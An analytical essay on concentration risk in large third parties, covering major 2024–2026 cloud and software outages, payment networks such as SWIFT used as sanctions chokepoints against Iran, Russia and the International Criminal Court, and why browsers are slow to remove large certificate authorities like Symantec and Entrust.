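
In all four software outages, service took much longer to recover than the original fault took to fix. The times below run from the first failures or, for CrowdStrike, from the release of the file.

| Outage | What could change without a person's approval | Fault corrected after | Service normal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | nothing, but staff could update every customer at once | 78 minutes | about ten days (99% of machines) |
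| AWS | address records | 2 h 37 min | 14 h 32 min |
| Cloudflare | list of bot features | 3 h 10 min | 5 h 46 min |
| Microsoft 365 | which gateway handled the traffic | 15 h, on some servers | 23 h 50 min |

CrowdStrike's customers had to repair machines by hand. At the other three suppliers, the work that had piled up during the outage helped prolong it. Programs that get no answer usually try again, so a recovering service may face more requests than on a normal day, with fewer machines to handle them. Letting users back gradually helps, but each user waits longer.

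### Staged release, rollback and failing safely

In a staged release, the supplier sends a change to a small group of machines and watches them before sending it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines first and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its rule files, and customers can now choose when and where to install them.

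Detecting rare faults requires a bigger test group. If a change crashes one machine in 10,000, a group of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of showing at least one crash, while a group of 50,000 has a chance of over 99%. Releasing a change in stages also can't catch a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft installed its July fix gradually over several weeks, and all the groups looked healthy.

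CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out these files quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and customers at the end of a slow release go without protection in the meantime. That is a good reason not to delay a release by a week, but a much weaker reason not to delay it by an hour, which would have been long enough to reveal a fault that crashed machines almost immediately.

Automatic rollback, which restores the previous version when errors rise, works only if the supplier can still reach the broken machines and knows which change to undo. The machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Microsoft's usual rollback tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was months old, so its engineers had to write an update.

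CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both trusted their own files too much. Software that fails safely rejects a bad file and keeps using the last good one. CrowdStrike has added a check that stops its program from reading past the end of the list, and Cloudflare promised to treat the files it generates as cautiously as files from users.

The safe state isn't always obvious. Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of its software, which didn't crash on the oversized file but gave every visitor a score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked real people too.

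On 5 May 2026, Germany's registry for .de addresses made a mistake while replacing a cryptographic key and began publishing invalid signatures. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare reveals what’s behind major internet outages* (2026) reports that systems which check these signatures then rejected every .de address for several hours, although the network itself was working. Rejecting a bad signature is the right response to a forgery, but there was no attacker. A bank would probably still prefer that behaviour, but a hospital trying to look up a phone number might not.

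### What the outages cost

The published estimates come mostly from insurance analysts, and they measure different things.

| Outage | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion (Parametrix) | direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| AWS | $38 million to $581 million (CyberCube) | insured losses |
| Microsoft 365 | $300 million to $500 million (Morningstar DBRS) | insured losses |

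Parametrix, which insures firms against cloud outages, expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses it estimated from the CrowdStrike outage. Many policies pay only after an outage has lasted several hours. These estimates came out within days and relied on models of who uses which supplier, not on completed claims. The wide range for AWS probably shows how uncertain they are.

Estimates based on an average cost per hour are weaker still. Haranas cites New Relic's figure of $1.85 million an hour for a serious outage, and *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) cites Splunk's figure of $900,000. Both companies sell software for monitoring outages, so they benefit from high estimates. Multiplying either figure by thousands of customers also treats sales that were only delayed until the next day as lost.

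Customers bear most of the losses from these outages. Cloud contracts usually limit compensation to credits on future bills, which are worth far less than a day's lost business. Suppliers therefore have less reason to prevent outages, although they can still lose customers and their reputation.

### Is a big supplier still the safer choice?

A single firm is often better off with a large cloud supplier than with its own servers. A firm that depended completely on the affected AWS services lost 14.5 hours, or about 0.17% of the year. A firm whose own servers were down 1% of the time would lose almost 88 hours a year. Few small firms could afford engineers on call all night or spare equipment in another city. Small firms also rarely publish post-mortems when their own servers fail, so counts of well-known cloud outages make suppliers look less reliable, relative to self-hosting, than they are.

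Good figures on how often these customers would have had outages on their own equipment are scarce. A vendor's tracker, cited by Financial Express, recorded 62 major outages at four large suppliers from January 2020 to 10 November 2026, 18 of them in 2026. That suggests supplier outages are becoming more frequent, but the tracker doesn't include figures for the alternative.

A shared supplier can increase total harm even if it is much more reliable. Suppose it is down on 0.5% of days, half as often as each of the 100 firms would be with its own supplier. Every firm gains by joining it. But if harm is measured as the square of the number of firms down at once, the average daily total is 50, compared with 1.99 for independent suppliers. The shared supplier would have to be down on less than 0.02% of days to cause less harm than independent ones. If harm simply adds up from firm to firm, sharing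 is better whenever the supplier is down on less than 1% of days. The better choice therefore depends on whether customers can turn to someone else, which differs between a streaming service and a country's pharmacies.

A firm can keep some of the benefit and reduce the risk by having a second way to do its most urgent work. During the AWS outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Air India temporarily rerouted its email during the Microsoft outage. A second supplier helps less if it depends on the same software or data centre as the first.

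### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators used to supervise a bank's contract with its cloud supplier but had little power over the supplier itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers. The authorities consider how many financial firms use a supplier, how important those firms are and how easily the firms could replace it. DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier of an important service.

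The authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage. The list included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare or CrowdStrike. Each listed supplier has a lead supervisor that can demand documents, inspect the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, the supervisor can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations aren't binding, but as a last resort national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a supplier. Ordering firms to stop using a supplier as large as AWS could cause the disruption the order is meant to prevent.

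In Britain, the Treasury designates which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and the two main financial regulators supervise them. These suppliers must test whether they could keep operating through a severe disruption and must report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025, but they did not yet apply to any supplier when AWS failed that October because the Treasury had designated none.

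Inspectors might well have asked CrowdStrike why it sent files to every customer at once, but they would have been less likely to find AWS's race condition, which its own engineers had missed. Neither regime limits how many firms can use the same supplier, and official supervision may make a large supplier more attractive. After its November outage, Microsoft said it would divide its gateway capacity into separate parts and make its failure zones smaller, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*. Customers could then keep the same supplier with less risk of all losing service at once, provided a failure in one part doesn't spread to the others.

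## Payment networks as instruments of state pressure

The software and cloud suppliers cut off their customers by accident when their systems failed, but a government can also order a third party to cut someone off. The harm then comes from a system working as designed. A chokepoint is a hub that can do someone serious harm by shutting them out, because no good substitute exists. The best-known chokepoints are in international payments, and governments have used them against Iran, Russia and, since 2025, the judges of an international court.

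### How a cross-border payment runs

Suppose a Turkish furniture maker owes a Brazilian timber merchant $100,000. Dollars in this kind of trade are mostly balances at American banks, so the Turkish bank keeps a dollar account at a bank in New York, its "correspondent". The Brazilian bank has an account at another New York bank. The payment runs like this:

1. The Turkish bank takes the money from the furniture maker's account and sends its correspondent a payment instruction.
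2. The correspondent deducts $100,000 from the Turkish bank's account and pays the Brazilian bank's correspondent through an American payment system.
3. The second correspondent adds $100,000 to the Brazilian bank's account and sends it a message.
4. The Brazilian bank credits the merchant.

SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages in steps 1 and 3 but never holds the money. According to *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023), 239 banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973. European banks feared depending on a messaging system that Citibank was trying to impose on them. By 2020 SWIFT connected more than 11,000 institutions and carried 37.7 million messages a day. About 39% of the value of payments was in dollars and 37% in euros, but in trade finance the dollar's share was 86%.

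A government can interfere with this payment through SWIFT or through the American correspondent banks. If SWIFT disconnects the Turkish bank, the bank can still send instructions by email or telephone, though these are slower and easier to forge. If no American bank will keep an account for the Turkish bank, it has no dollars to send, and another way of sending instructions won't help. SWIFT has to obey Belgian and EU law, while the correspondents have to obey American law. Neither the furniture maker nor the merchant is American, but both depend on two American banks that must refuse payments for anyone under American sanctions.

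Correspondents also have to watch for money laundering, and authorities can sometimes hold them liable for a foreign bank's violations. This makes banks in small or risky countries unprofitable customers. Cipriani and colleagues report that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 22% between 2011 and 2019, although the value of cross-border payments kept growing.

### Farrell and Newman's theory

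*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that networks like SWIFT give some states lasting power over others. Businesses build such networks to save money, and newcomers tend to join the one with the most members. If a bank can reach 11,000 others through SWIFT but only 1,000 of them through a cheaper rival, switching entirely to the rival would cut it off from 10,000 banks. The largest network therefore grows and becomes hard to replace.

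A state with power over the hub can read the traffic. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The state can also exclude opponents from the hub or penalise them for using it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

The theory has three conditions:

- Traffic has to pass through one or a few hubs that are hard to avoid.
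- The state needs legal or physical control over them.
- It needs laws and agencies that let it demand data or order an exclusion.

If the hubs are spread over several countries, those countries may have to act together. The world oil market has no single point of control because it has too many buyers and sellers. The EU has legal power over SWIFT, but its members had to agree unanimously on sanctions, and it has no equivalent of OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs American sanctions. The United States read a great deal of internet traffic but rarely forced its technology companies to exclude anyone, partly because it lacked the legal tools and partly because it thought an open internet served its interests.

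Farrell and Newman call their case studies a "plausibility probe". They studied only two networks, so their evidence shows that the mechanism exists but is much less informative about how often it works.

### Reading SWIFT's messages after 2001

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy at a data centre in Virginia, so it was hard for SWIFT to refuse.

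The first subpoenas covered every message within a set period, according to Cipriani and colleagues, and later ones were limited to particular dates and countries. The programme stayed secret until American newspapers revealed it in 2006. Bank customers could not have noticed it, because reading a payment instruction does not change how the payment arrives.

Treasury officials said that in 2007–08 CIA counter-terrorism analysts searched less than 1% of the messages the Treasury had received. This is only mildly reassuring, since the officials were describing their own programme and the Treasury also had the messages the analysts didn't search.

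In 2007 the EU and the United States agreed that the Treasury could use the data only against terrorism and keep it for no more than five years. SWIFT also reorganised its data centres so that most countries' messages no longer passed through the American one. A later agreement provides for sending payment messages from the EU to the Treasury, so Cipriani and colleagues seem to overstate the change when they conclude that American surveillance can't reach this traffic. According to Farrell and Newman, the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved of the programme as long as the United States shared what it found. In a 2017 review, the European Commission called the programme an important and efficient tool, but outsiders can't easily check that judgment because most of the evidence is secret.

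### Iran in 2012 and 2018

SWIFT had usually resisted calls to exclude anyone. In 2004 human rights groups asked it to disconnect banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, and SWIFT refused because no EU law required it.

Iran was different because the United States and the EU both wanted it cut off from SWIFT. In January 2012 an American campaign group accused SWIFT of helping Iran to finance its nuclear programme. In February a US Senate committee backed a proposal to allow sanctions on SWIFT. The EU then prohibited SWIFT from serving certain Iranian banks, including the central bank, and SWIFT disconnected them in March, a step its chief executive called "extraordinary and unprecedented".

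Iran's crude oil exports fell by roughly half between 2011 and 2013. But the EU had also stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States was pressing other countries to buy less, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of losing SWIFT. The evidence that Iran's government cared about the exclusion is better. It made lifting the SWIFT ban a priority in the nuclear negotiations, the 2015 agreement included it, and SWIFT reconnected the banks in 2016.

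In 2018 the United States left the agreement and gave SWIFT six months to disconnect the Iranian banks again or face sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement, and no EU law required SWIFT to comply. SWIFT disconnected them anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system.

This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which power over a hub belongs to the country where it is based. Farrell and Newman thought the United States would have found it difficult to act alone in 2012 against united European opposition. In 2018 the United States got its way by threatening SWIFT, which couldn't function if American banks had to stop dealing with it. SWIFT was based in Belgium under European law, but in this case that didn't protect its users from American policy.

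### The Russian banks

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the European Parliament urged EU governments to exclude Russia from SWIFT. The resolution wasn't binding, and SWIFT objected to it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan agreed to exclude some Russian banks from the network. SWIFT disconnected seven Russian and three Belarusian banks on 12 March and another three Russian banks in June. These included Sberbank and VTB, Russia's two largest banks, according to Global Finance.

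The EU at first left Gazprombank connected to SWIFT so that European countries could keep paying for Russian gas. Russia had a record trade surplus in 2022, because energy prices soared and its imports fell, so excluding other Russian banks didn't stop it from getting paid. The exclusion may still have made payments slower and more expensive. Researchers can't easily isolate that effect, because governments also froze Russia's reserves and restricted exports to it within weeks, and many Western companies left.

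### The money at Euroclear

Before the war, Russia's central bank kept part of its foreign reserves in bonds at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. A depository normally keeps a client's bonds off its balance sheet because they still belong to the client. The EU froze the Russian assets in 2022. As the bonds matured, their issuers repaid them in cash. Euroclear had to hold this cash and still owes it to the central bank. At the end of September 2026, Euroclear's balance sheet totalled €244 billion, including €204 billion in frozen Russian assets, according to Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026). Euroclear owes about €185 billion of that to the central bank, and other Russian investors own much of the rest.

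Euroclear invests the cash, which earned €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the interest goes to the EU for Ukraine, and these payments have totaled €8 billion since July 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). In the same period of 2026, the sanctions and Russia's countermeasures cost Euroclear €233 million directly, mostly money set aside for claims in Russian courts, and another €27 million in lost business income.

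The EU renewed the freeze at regular intervals until 12 December 2025, when it adopted a regulation that keeps the assets frozen indefinitely. It was also considering a European Commission proposal to borrow the cash from Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine, which would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Russia's central bank called this illegal and threatened to sue in courts around the world, according to Real.gr's *Η κεντρική τράπεζα Ρωσίας προσφεύγει στη δικαιοσύνη*. Belgium worried about having to find the money quickly if the sanctions ended. EU leaders decided that December to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine instead and left the Russian cash at Euroclear.

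Ukrainian politicians still want the EU to transfer the Russian assets held at Euroclear. In November 2026 Valérie Urbain, the head of Euroclear Bank, warned that transferring the assets without the matching debts would bankrupt the bank, according to Vedomosti's *Урбен* (2026). If the EU took €185 billion in cash, Euroclear would have about €59 billion left and would still owe Russia €185 billion. The EU could take over the debt too, but a court outside Europe might still order Euroclear to pay. EU officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the assets is at the bottom of their list of options.

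Russia's central bank has meanwhile sued in several places. In March 2026 it challenged the December regulation at the EU's court in Luxembourg (Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа*, 2026). In May, after closed hearings, a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay 18.2 trillion roubles, or roughly €200 billion (Topky's *Moskva priznáva obrovské odškodné*). Euroclear doesn't recognise the court's jurisdiction and said the assets would stay frozen, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*Euroclear refuses to unfreeze Russian Central Bank’s assets*, 2026). In July the EU changed its rules to let European courts forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. Euroclear can't obey both the EU and the Moscow court, and every asset it holds outside Europe is a possible target for enforcement.

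### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. The United States and Israel are not members, but the court claims jurisdiction over crimes anyone commits on a member's territory. In 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people involved in cases against citizens of the United States or of allies that haven't accepted the court's jurisdiction. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. By December the sanctions list included eleven judges and prosecutors, all named in Common Dreams' *ICC Slams New US Sanctions on Judges* (2025).

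US sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court forbid Americans and American companies to deal with them. Judge Beti Hohler told the European Parliament that her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts were blocked or closed overnight, according to ERR's *Mitmed ICC kohtunikud jäid USA sanktsioonide hammasrataste vahele*. Judge Kimberly Prost lost credit cards issued in the Netherlands and Canada. Prosecutor Karim Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denies cutting him off. The court has since replaced Microsoft's office software with a German product, openDesk. These last examples come from Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty* (2026).

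Some European banks have closed the judges' accounts even though American law doesn't necessarily bind them (Realtid's *Stängda konton*). They are afraid of coming under American sanctions themselves. Suppose a bank earns b a year from a customer, and keeping the account brings a probability q of an American penalty that would cost the bank L. It makes financial sense to keep the account only if

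b > qL.

Even a very unlikely penalty can give a bank reason to close an account. If the customer brings in €1,000 a year and the penalty would cost €1 billion, the bank should close the account unless the risk is below one in a million.

The EU's Blocking Statute can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Suppose the bank faced a 5% chance of a €1 million fine under the statute for closing the account. Keeping the account would then make sense if the risk from the US was below about one in 20,000. The statute would change the decision only for banks that already think that risk is tiny. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) makes a similar point about large Dutch banks. Belgium has still asked the EU to activate the statute for the court, according to Shafaq News' *Widespread condemnation of US sanctions against the ICC*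 (2026).

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* (2026) explains that one licence lets the court keep paying salaries and rent and receive its members' contributions until 7 April 2027. Another, with no end date, permits cloud services and office software. Neither covers the people already under sanctions. Companies outside the United States can also face penalties, for example if they pay the court through an American bank.

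The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the aim of sanctioning the International Criminal Court was "crippling its ability to operate", but that he still hoped for a diplomatic solution (The Jewish Press' *US Sanctions Entire International Criminal Court in The Hague* (2026)). Three of the court's judges are suing the American government over the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

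### What the alternatives can replace

Countries that fear exclusion have built systems of their own, but most replace only part of a cross-border payment.

| System | What it does | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CIPS (China, 2015) | settles payments in yuan and carries messages | about 80 trillion yuan in 2021 and 175 trillion in 2024 |
| SPFS (Russia, begun in 2014) | carries messages | over 400 banks by 2022, mostly from Russia and other former Soviet republics |
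| INSTEX (Europe, 2019) | offset debts from trade with Iran | first transaction in March 2020, closed in 2023 |

Russia's SPFS lets banks exchange payment instructions without SWIFT, but they still need somewhere to hold and move the money. In 2021 it carried about 20% of transfers within Russia. It had users in 52 countries in April 2022, when Russia's central bank stopped publishing their names, which made it harder to count the foreign banks that use it.

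CIPS goes further because it also settles payments, and yuan payments don't need an American correspondent bank. IESE Insight links the origins of CIPS to Iran's exclusion in 2012, while Cipriani and colleagues point to China's wish to promote its currency abroad. The timing fits both explanations. Most CIPS payments still used SWIFT messages in 2022, so growth at CIPS is better evidence of increased yuan use than of banks leaving SWIFT.

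INSTEX tried to avoid sending money across the border. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medicine to Iran and a French company buys €1 million of Iranian goods. The French company pays the German one, and the Iranian buyer of the medicine pays the Iranian seller of the goods. The two sides exchange messages about the payments, but no money crosses the border. This works only if trade is roughly balanced, and Europe bought very little from Iran after it stopped buying Iranian oil. European companies also feared American sanctions however they were paid. INSTEX completed only one transaction.

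Trading in local currencies has a similar problem. India buys far more from Russia than it sells to Russia, and by 2023 Russia had piled up billions of rupees that it struggled to spend. Local currencies are more practical for Russia and China because each buys a lot from the other, and Russian officials say the two countries now settle nearly all their trade in roubles and yuan.

### Enforcing law, and losing users

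The main argument for exclusion is that it can enforce international rules without military force. Iran's exclusion from 2012 to 2016 is probably the best example, because the United States and the EU shared a clear aim and lifted the exclusion when Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. Freezing Russia's reserves also keeps the money available for a later settlement, whereas spending it would be hard to undo.

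But this argument depends on whose law a state is enforcing. In 2018 European governments thought the United States was breaking an agreement, and SWIFT still had to choose between serving its users and complying with American sanctions. In the court's case, the target is an institution that its 125 member states created to enforce international law. The United States replies that it never joined and that nobody gave the court authority over Americans. The payment system works the same way whichever side is right, since a correspondent bank only checks whether a name is on the list.

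Critics also warn that every exclusion gives other users a reason to leave. In 2014 Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman take the danger seriously but expect it to come mainly from American allies, because European countries already control some hubs and could build others. American officials seem to share some of this concern. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University quoted by Cybernews, sees the court's software licence as an attempt to avoid strengthening the European campaign for digital independence.

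So far the figures show countries preparing to leave SWIFT more than leaving it. SWIFT carried about 6.5 billion messages in 2016 and more than 9.5 billion in 2020, although it disconnected Iran for a second time in between. Its message formats are public, so a bank can join CIPS or SPFS with little extra work and keep using SWIFT. Such a backup doesn't reduce SWIFT's traffic until someone needs it, and traffic figures would therefore give little warning of a sudden departure.

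Central banks haven't abandoned the dollar either. Its share of their disclosed reserves fell from about 71% in 1999 to about 59% at the end of 2021, before the freeze on Russia's reserves. It fell by only about one more percentage point over the next three years. But reserves change slowly, and a central bank that fears sanctions has few other places to put hundreds of billions of dollars. Euros wouldn't have helped Russia, since the EU froze those too. Urbain says that international investors have begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law. However, the head of a depository has good reason to emphasise that risk, and Euroclear reported record business income in 2026.

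European governments have talked about building their own payment channels since at least 2018, and INSTEX was the main result. Whether they will do more for the court should become clearer by 7 April 2027, when its main licence expires.

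## Why large third parties are spared

A government can cut one bank off from a payment network within days, but closing the network would cut off every bank that uses it. Authorities therefore rarely close a large third party, even one that has failed badly. Its owners know this, so they have less reason to be careful.

### The supervisor's choice and the owner's

After a failure, a supervisor can keep the third party open and risk another failure, or close it and make its users move. Closing it makes sense if the expected harm from keeping it open exceeds the harm from moving everyone.

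The cost of moving customers away from a third party grows with its size. If it takes $100 of staff time to move one customer, moving 30,000 costs $3 million and moving 3 million costs $300 million. The harm often grows with size too, but a tiny certificate authority can do almost as much damage as a huge one. A supervisor that weighs harm against cost fairly could therefore remove a small authority but keep a large one that committed the same fault.

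The owner has a different calculation to make. Suppose taking care costs c and lowers the chance of a failure by d. After a failure, the supervisor closes the business with probability q, which destroys its value to the owner, V. Care then saves the owner d·q·V on average, so it pays only if

d·q·V ≥ c.

Suppose d is 5%, V is 100 and c is 2. If closure is certain after a failure (q = 1), care saves 5, which is more than it costs. If q is 0.2, care saves only 1, and the owner does better by being careless. The break-even point is q = 0.4.

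The formula leaves out fines, lawsuits and customers who leave on their own, so it understates the owner's reasons to be careful. But customers don't always leave. Someone who runs a website and fears losing its certificates has some reason to buy them from the authority that browsers would find hardest to remove, which makes that authority even bigger.

### Symantec

In January 2015 the American security company Symantec accounted for more than 30% of the web's valid certificates. It had bought several of the oldest authorities, including VeriSign and Thawte. That September, Google discovered that Thawte had issued a certificate for google.com during a test, and later made Symantec log all its new certificates publicly.

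Further questionable certificates came to light in January 2017. Symantec first reported 127, but Google's engineers put the number at at least 30,000, a figure Symantec disputed. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) says that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations' security was poor.

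Google proposed a gradual removal in March 2017 and settled the dates in July. Markham (2017), in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, passed the plan on to a Mozilla mailing list:

- From 1 December 2017, Symantec's old systems could no longer issue certificates that Chrome would accept.
- On 17 April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates they had issued before June 2016.
- On 23 October 2018, it would reject all the others.

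The certificates from before June 2016 were the riskiest, because Symantec hadn't had to log all of them. Google originally wanted to reject them in August 2017, and Mozilla in December. Google chose April 2018 because website operators needed time and many of them stop changing their systems at the end of the year. These certificates therefore stayed in use eight months longer than Google had first proposed, largely because so many sites depended on them.

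One person on the list accused Symantec of still playing "too big to fail". Another pointed out that browsers had dropped DigiNotar abruptly and "the world did not end". A third replied that DigiNotar had been a local authority and was much less risky to remove. Several wanted Mozilla to move before Google. But if Firefox alone blocked a site, its users would probably blame Firefox, so even some who disliked the delay recommended keeping to Google's dates.

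Removing Symantec caused problems for users. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed eleven of Symantec's twelve roots in 2020, then put them back because so many users complained. The trouble arose partly because some software used Debian's list to check programs, which the list was never meant for. A supervisor can't easily know about such uses before it closes a third party.

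Removal ended DigiNotar's business, and the security news site Naked Security describes it as "pretty much game over for the CA's business". Symantec, however, was able to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a 30% stake in DigiCert. Entrust, the next large authority to lose Google's trust, also found a buyer. Sectigo took over its public certificate business at the beginning of 2025, according to Biometric Update.

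The threat of closure is weaker if the owner can sell the business after a failure. If a business worth 100 can still be sold for 60, the owner stands to lose only 40. With d at 5%, care then saves 2 even if removal is certain, just enough to cover its cost.

### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

Google's policy is that a certificate authority must bring Chrome's users more value than risk. In June 2024 it decided that Entrust, one of the oldest authorities, no longer did. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of broken rules, unkept promises to improve and no measurable progress. Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued from 12 November, but would accept earlier ones until they expired.

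Google treated Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary the same way a year later, for much the same reasons (Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025)). It announced the decision on 30 May and set the cut-off at 31 July.

| Authority | Size | Fault | When browsers rejected new certificates | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | small, mainly Dutch | intruder forged at least 531 certificates | within days | rejected |
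| Symantec, 2017–18 | over 30% of valid certificates in 2015 | poor oversight of other issuers | 4 months after the final plan | rejected in two steps, 9 and 15 months after the final plan |
| Entrust, 2024 | far smaller than Symantec | years of broken rules and promises | 4½ months after the announcement | accepted until they expired |
| Chunghwa and Netlock, 2025 | small, mainly national | broken rules and promises | 2 months after the announcement | accepted until they expired |
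| eMudhra, 2026 | about 30,000 certificates to replace | eight private keys that anyone could guess | same day, for the weak keys | Google and Mozilla let older ones expire |

Symantec's long phase-out looks less generous compared with later cases. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's last certificates 15 months after the final plan, or 19 months after the first proposal. By 2024, browsers accepted website certificates for about 13 months at most, so a certificate that Entrust issued on the last permitted day could work until December 2025, more than 17 months after Google's announcement. For Chunghwa and Netlock, the equivalent period was 15 months.

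Symantec's certificates could last about three years, so if Google had let them all expire, some would have worked until 2020. Shorter lifetimes have since made it possible to remove an authority without forcing its customers to replace their certificates early.

### Size or severity?

Perhaps browsers moved quickly against DigiNotar and eMudhra mainly because their faults were worse, not because they were small. Ma and colleagues graded the removals from Mozilla's list by urgency, and rated DigiNotar's high and Symantec's medium. Entrust's fault was arguably milder still. Its chief executive, quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* (2024), said the events behind Google's decision had "no security implications". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Google too complained about competence and reliability, not an attack.

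In theory both should matter. Suppose a faulty authority causes expected harm of h for every month it remains, and the cost of moving its customers is K/t if they get t months to do it. The total, ht + K/t, is lowest when

t = √(K/h).

An authority with four times as many customers should then get twice as much notice, and one whose fault is four times as dangerous should get half as much.

Chunghwa and Netlock were small, yet they got two months' notice and kept their existing certificates, which suggests that severity matters. The Symantec case suggests that size matters too, since the date for rejecting the riskiest certificates changed between March and July 2017 even though the fault stayed the same.

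The best test of whether size protects an authority would be a large one with a fault as bad as DigiNotar's. The closest case is Comodo, which was one of the three largest authorities when an intruder broke into it in March 2011, four months before DigiNotar's first forgery. Browsers continued to trust it. However, the intruder had used the account of one of Comodo's partners and obtained only nine certificates, which Comodo revoked as soon as it discovered them. DigiNotar's intruder controlled the company's certificate servers, and DigiNotar kept quiet for weeks. Comodo might well have survived even if it had been small.

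Neither explanation accounts for CNNIC, a Chinese certificate authority. In 2015 Google found that a company working under CNNIC had issued forged certificates. Ma and colleagues class this as a high-severity case, yet Mozilla kept accepting certificates that CNNIC had issued before April 2015 and didn't remove it completely until July 2017. CNNIC's size probably doesn't explain the delay, because Apple removed CNNIC in 2015 and had to make exceptions for only 1,429 certificates.

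Whether browsers could still rely on the older certificates probably mattered more. They could rely on CNNIC's, and mostly on Entrust's. Nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were genuine, and anyone with eMudhra's weak keys could have backdated a new certificate.

### How often failure leads to removal

Browser vendors had forgiven Entrust many times before 2024. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces the company's problems with Mozilla and other root programs back to 2020. *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (Unmitigated Risk, 2025), a practitioner's blog post, says that removal rarely follows a single incident and usually follows a pattern of repeated mistakes and broken promises.

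If an authority has one serious failure a year and browsers remove it after the sixth, q averages one in six, or about 17%. That is well below the 40% needed to make care worthwhile in the earlier example. A sensible owner would see the risk rise with each failure and improve in time, but Entrust evidently didn't improve enough.

But forgiveness encourages authorities to report their own faults, which is how root programs learn about most of them. If every report led to removal, authorities would have good reason to hide their mistakes, as DigiNotar did.

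Small authorities can also argue that they are too important to punish. In 2024 Chunghwa issued 12,911 certificates that broke the rules and then resisted revoking them by the agreed deadline. According to The Stack (2025), it claimed that doing so could crash air traffic control, paralyse hospitals and bring down parts of the electricity grid. A technology chief at Sectigo, a competitor, told The Stack that an authority can revoke a certificate with one click. Customers have the harder job of installing a new one, which takes seconds if they have automated it and much longer if someone has to visit the machine.

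How easily customers can move also depends on how well they have prepared. The biggest certificate authority today is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates automatically. *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava, 2024) reports that Let's Encrypt issued 61% of the certificates found in a random sample of web addresses in January 2023. Its customers could probably switch faster than Symantec's because most of them already use automatic renewal. It is less clear whether the remaining authorities could take on that many customers in a week.

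For eMudhra, the threat of closure was weak for another reason. Its website certificates brought in about 1% of its revenue. Suppose the whole company is worth 100 and the certificate business is worth 1. Even if a failure were certain to close that business, the threat would justify spending at most 0.05 on care that lowers the risk of failure by five percentage points. The true figure is higher because a scandal can damage the rest of the company, which also sells identity technology to governments. eMudhra said that the risk to its reputation "cannot be quantified".

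### Keeping the clearing house and removing its owners

A website whose certificate authority fails can buy a certificate from another the same afternoon. But a clearing house's members may have contracts with it that run for decades, and there may be no other clearing house able to take them all. Governments therefore expect to keep large clearing houses running. Hong Kong's government helped pay to rescue one in 1987.

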